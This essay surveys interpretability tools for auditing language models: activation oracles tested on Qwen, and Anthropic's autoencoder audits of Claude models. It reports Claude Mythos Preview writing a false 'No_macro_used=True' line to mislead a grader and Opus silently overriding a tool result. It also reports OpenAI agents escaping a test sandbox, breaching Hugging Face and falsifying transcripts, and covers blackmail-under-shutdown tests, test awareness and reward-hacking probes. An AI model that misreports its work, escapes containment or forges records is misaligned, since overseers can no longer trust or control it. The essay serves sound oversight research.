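A secret word is relatively easy for an oracle to detect, because fine-tuning can leave traces of it throughout the model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on thoughts that come and go while a model works on a problem. On three tasks where recovering the nearby text could not help, the oracles did no better, or only slightly better, than chance. An earlier write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the detailed figures.

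For one task, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of maths problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. They looked for phrases that occurred in Qwen's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations from those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions. It never named the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where the problem was complete.

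The oracle may have failed partly because the activations lacked the information. Those for "That means we only need to" may not contain the missing length, in which case no oracle could find it there. The sycophancy task partly tests this. Qwen had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while a linear probe on the same activations scored 0.77. But the researchers tested the probe on the examples they had trained it on, so its score is too high, and there were only 20 prompts.

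The other failures are easier to interpret. When the researchers asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem that Qwen was about to solve, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8,369. About half of its answers to questions about Qwen's reasoning were too vague to be useful. It did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to backtrack. About 10% of these answers were correct and specific, but a language model could have inferred half of those from the text alone. When the researchers edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that Qwen backtracked for a different reason, every correct new answer repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

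A case study on censorship shows that an oracle can be right without reading a model's activations. Qwen contains accurate information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle correctly reported that Qwen was withholding information. But an ordinary copy of Qwen did about as well when given the transcript, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The researchers think training partly removed the oracle's own censorship. An auditor who skipped the test without activations would have concluded that the oracle got its answers from Qwen's activations.

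The oracles did add information in one experiment, in which the researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change, but a language model reading the output did not. Choosing from four options, the oracle was also right 66% of the time about the kind of turn Qwen's reasoning was taking, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the turn. However, there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

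These results apply to one family of released oracles. Bauer and colleagues report that their newer training data modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and invented details.

### Claude models before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody knows what an explainer should find in a model that is still in development, so its descriptions need outside evidence to support them. In these audits, the strength of that evidence varied a lot from case to case.

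Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. In one of these conversations, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user wrote "vodka", the first plausible hint of a Russian speaker. Opus still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before Opus began to use it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

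Opus seemed to have learned to guess a user's "real" native language from almost no evidence. The researchers suspected it had learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best-supported of the cases because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. Retraining without the faulty examples would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

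In another case, the researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool that they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch at that point rather than planned to deceive anyone.

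They checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features in the network affect one another and the output. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was reading the sum, and that the final answer depended more on this early result than on the tool's. This is good independent evidence that Opus calculated the answer in advance. The graph does not test the more reassuring claim that Opus had no plan to deceive. That claim depends on where the word "deception" did and did not appear in the descriptions, and a verbaliser can easily leave something out.

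The Mythos Preview case has the weakest support. During training, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a task. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, but none of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. The script proves that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it. The descriptions are the only direct evidence of the motive, although it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that line. As a follow-up, the researchers studied Opus 4.6 in the experiment with rewards for even numbers, and it also responded to a reward without mentioning it. This makes the interpretation of Mythos Preview's behaviour more plausible, but the evidence comes from a different model and a toy task.

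### Did the model suspect a test?

Safety tests often place a model in an invented situation. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude's good behaviour is less reassuring if it suspects that the situation is a test. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

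To measure how common this was, the researchers used the method described earlier, in which a grader reads descriptions of 50 random tokens and flags the transcript if it marks any of them positive. Two researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. According to Anthropic, the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although Opus never wrote down any suspicion in that test. It flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

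A model's suspicion can't be observed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rates changed when they ought to:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test.
- **Changed activations.** The researchers built a direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. On all six tests they tried, adding this direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
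- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests, for instance by turning an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

These results show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they are less convincing as evidence that Opus believes it is being tested. A verbaliser that recovered some of the prompt's text could recognise a benchmark question by itself, even if Opus had not. The rewritten prompts don't rule this out, because they would mislead the verbaliser in the same way as Opus. Changing the activations avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it mainly shows that the verbaliser can read a signal that the researchers put there.

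The method did badly on the blackmail test, where its results can be compared with what Opus wrote. Opus voiced suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The method sampled only fifty tokens from a reply that runs to thousands, so it could easily miss the sentence in which Opus voiced its suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a sentence did not mention a test. A low rate of flagged transcripts is therefore poor evidence that a model suspected nothing.

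### Reading the transcript or asking the model

In the Russian and calculator cases, people noticed the strange behaviour in ordinary output, and the descriptions then helped explain it. The transcript alone could not have shown that Opus was treating the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. An oracle would probably not have helped either, since nobody would have thought to ask it about the user's native language.

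Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use the autoencoder, rather than ask the model afterwards, to find out whether it suspected a test. A model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues that it missed while answering, and a deceptive model may lie. The verbaliser receives one activation at a time, so it has less information from which to draw new conclusions, and its training rewards it for describing what the activation contains. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements showing that the autoencoder works better than asking. A linear probe might also detect this suspicion.

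Investigators of real incidents have relied mostly on transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. METR had no access to the main model involved, and its 91-page report does not contain the word "activation". The incident shows why someone might want evidence that the model did not write, but it does not show whether an activation explainer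 would have provided that evidence.

Transcripts are much easier to review at scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic looked for more cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no others as serious. Writing fifty 500-token descriptions per transcript would take about 230 billion tokens for those 9.2 million alone.

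### What the tools are for now

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction over the past year. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, built up from their parts. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

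One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have caused real incidents, and investigators want to know what reasoning led to the model's actions.

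Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). As Henry notes, the team also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complicated environments, which describes the Hugging Face incident well.

For constant monitoring, other groups have chosen tools that do not produce explanations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to earn a reward, and uses probes to detect the cheating as it happens. A probe takes almost no compute, so it can check every token, and an auditor could then use a verbaliser on the few transcripts that the probe flags.

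The independent research group Transluce wants explanations to come with evidence. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model on a large collection of experiments on another model. An auditor could ask it whether the target treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity. The oversight model would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it as evidence for its answer.
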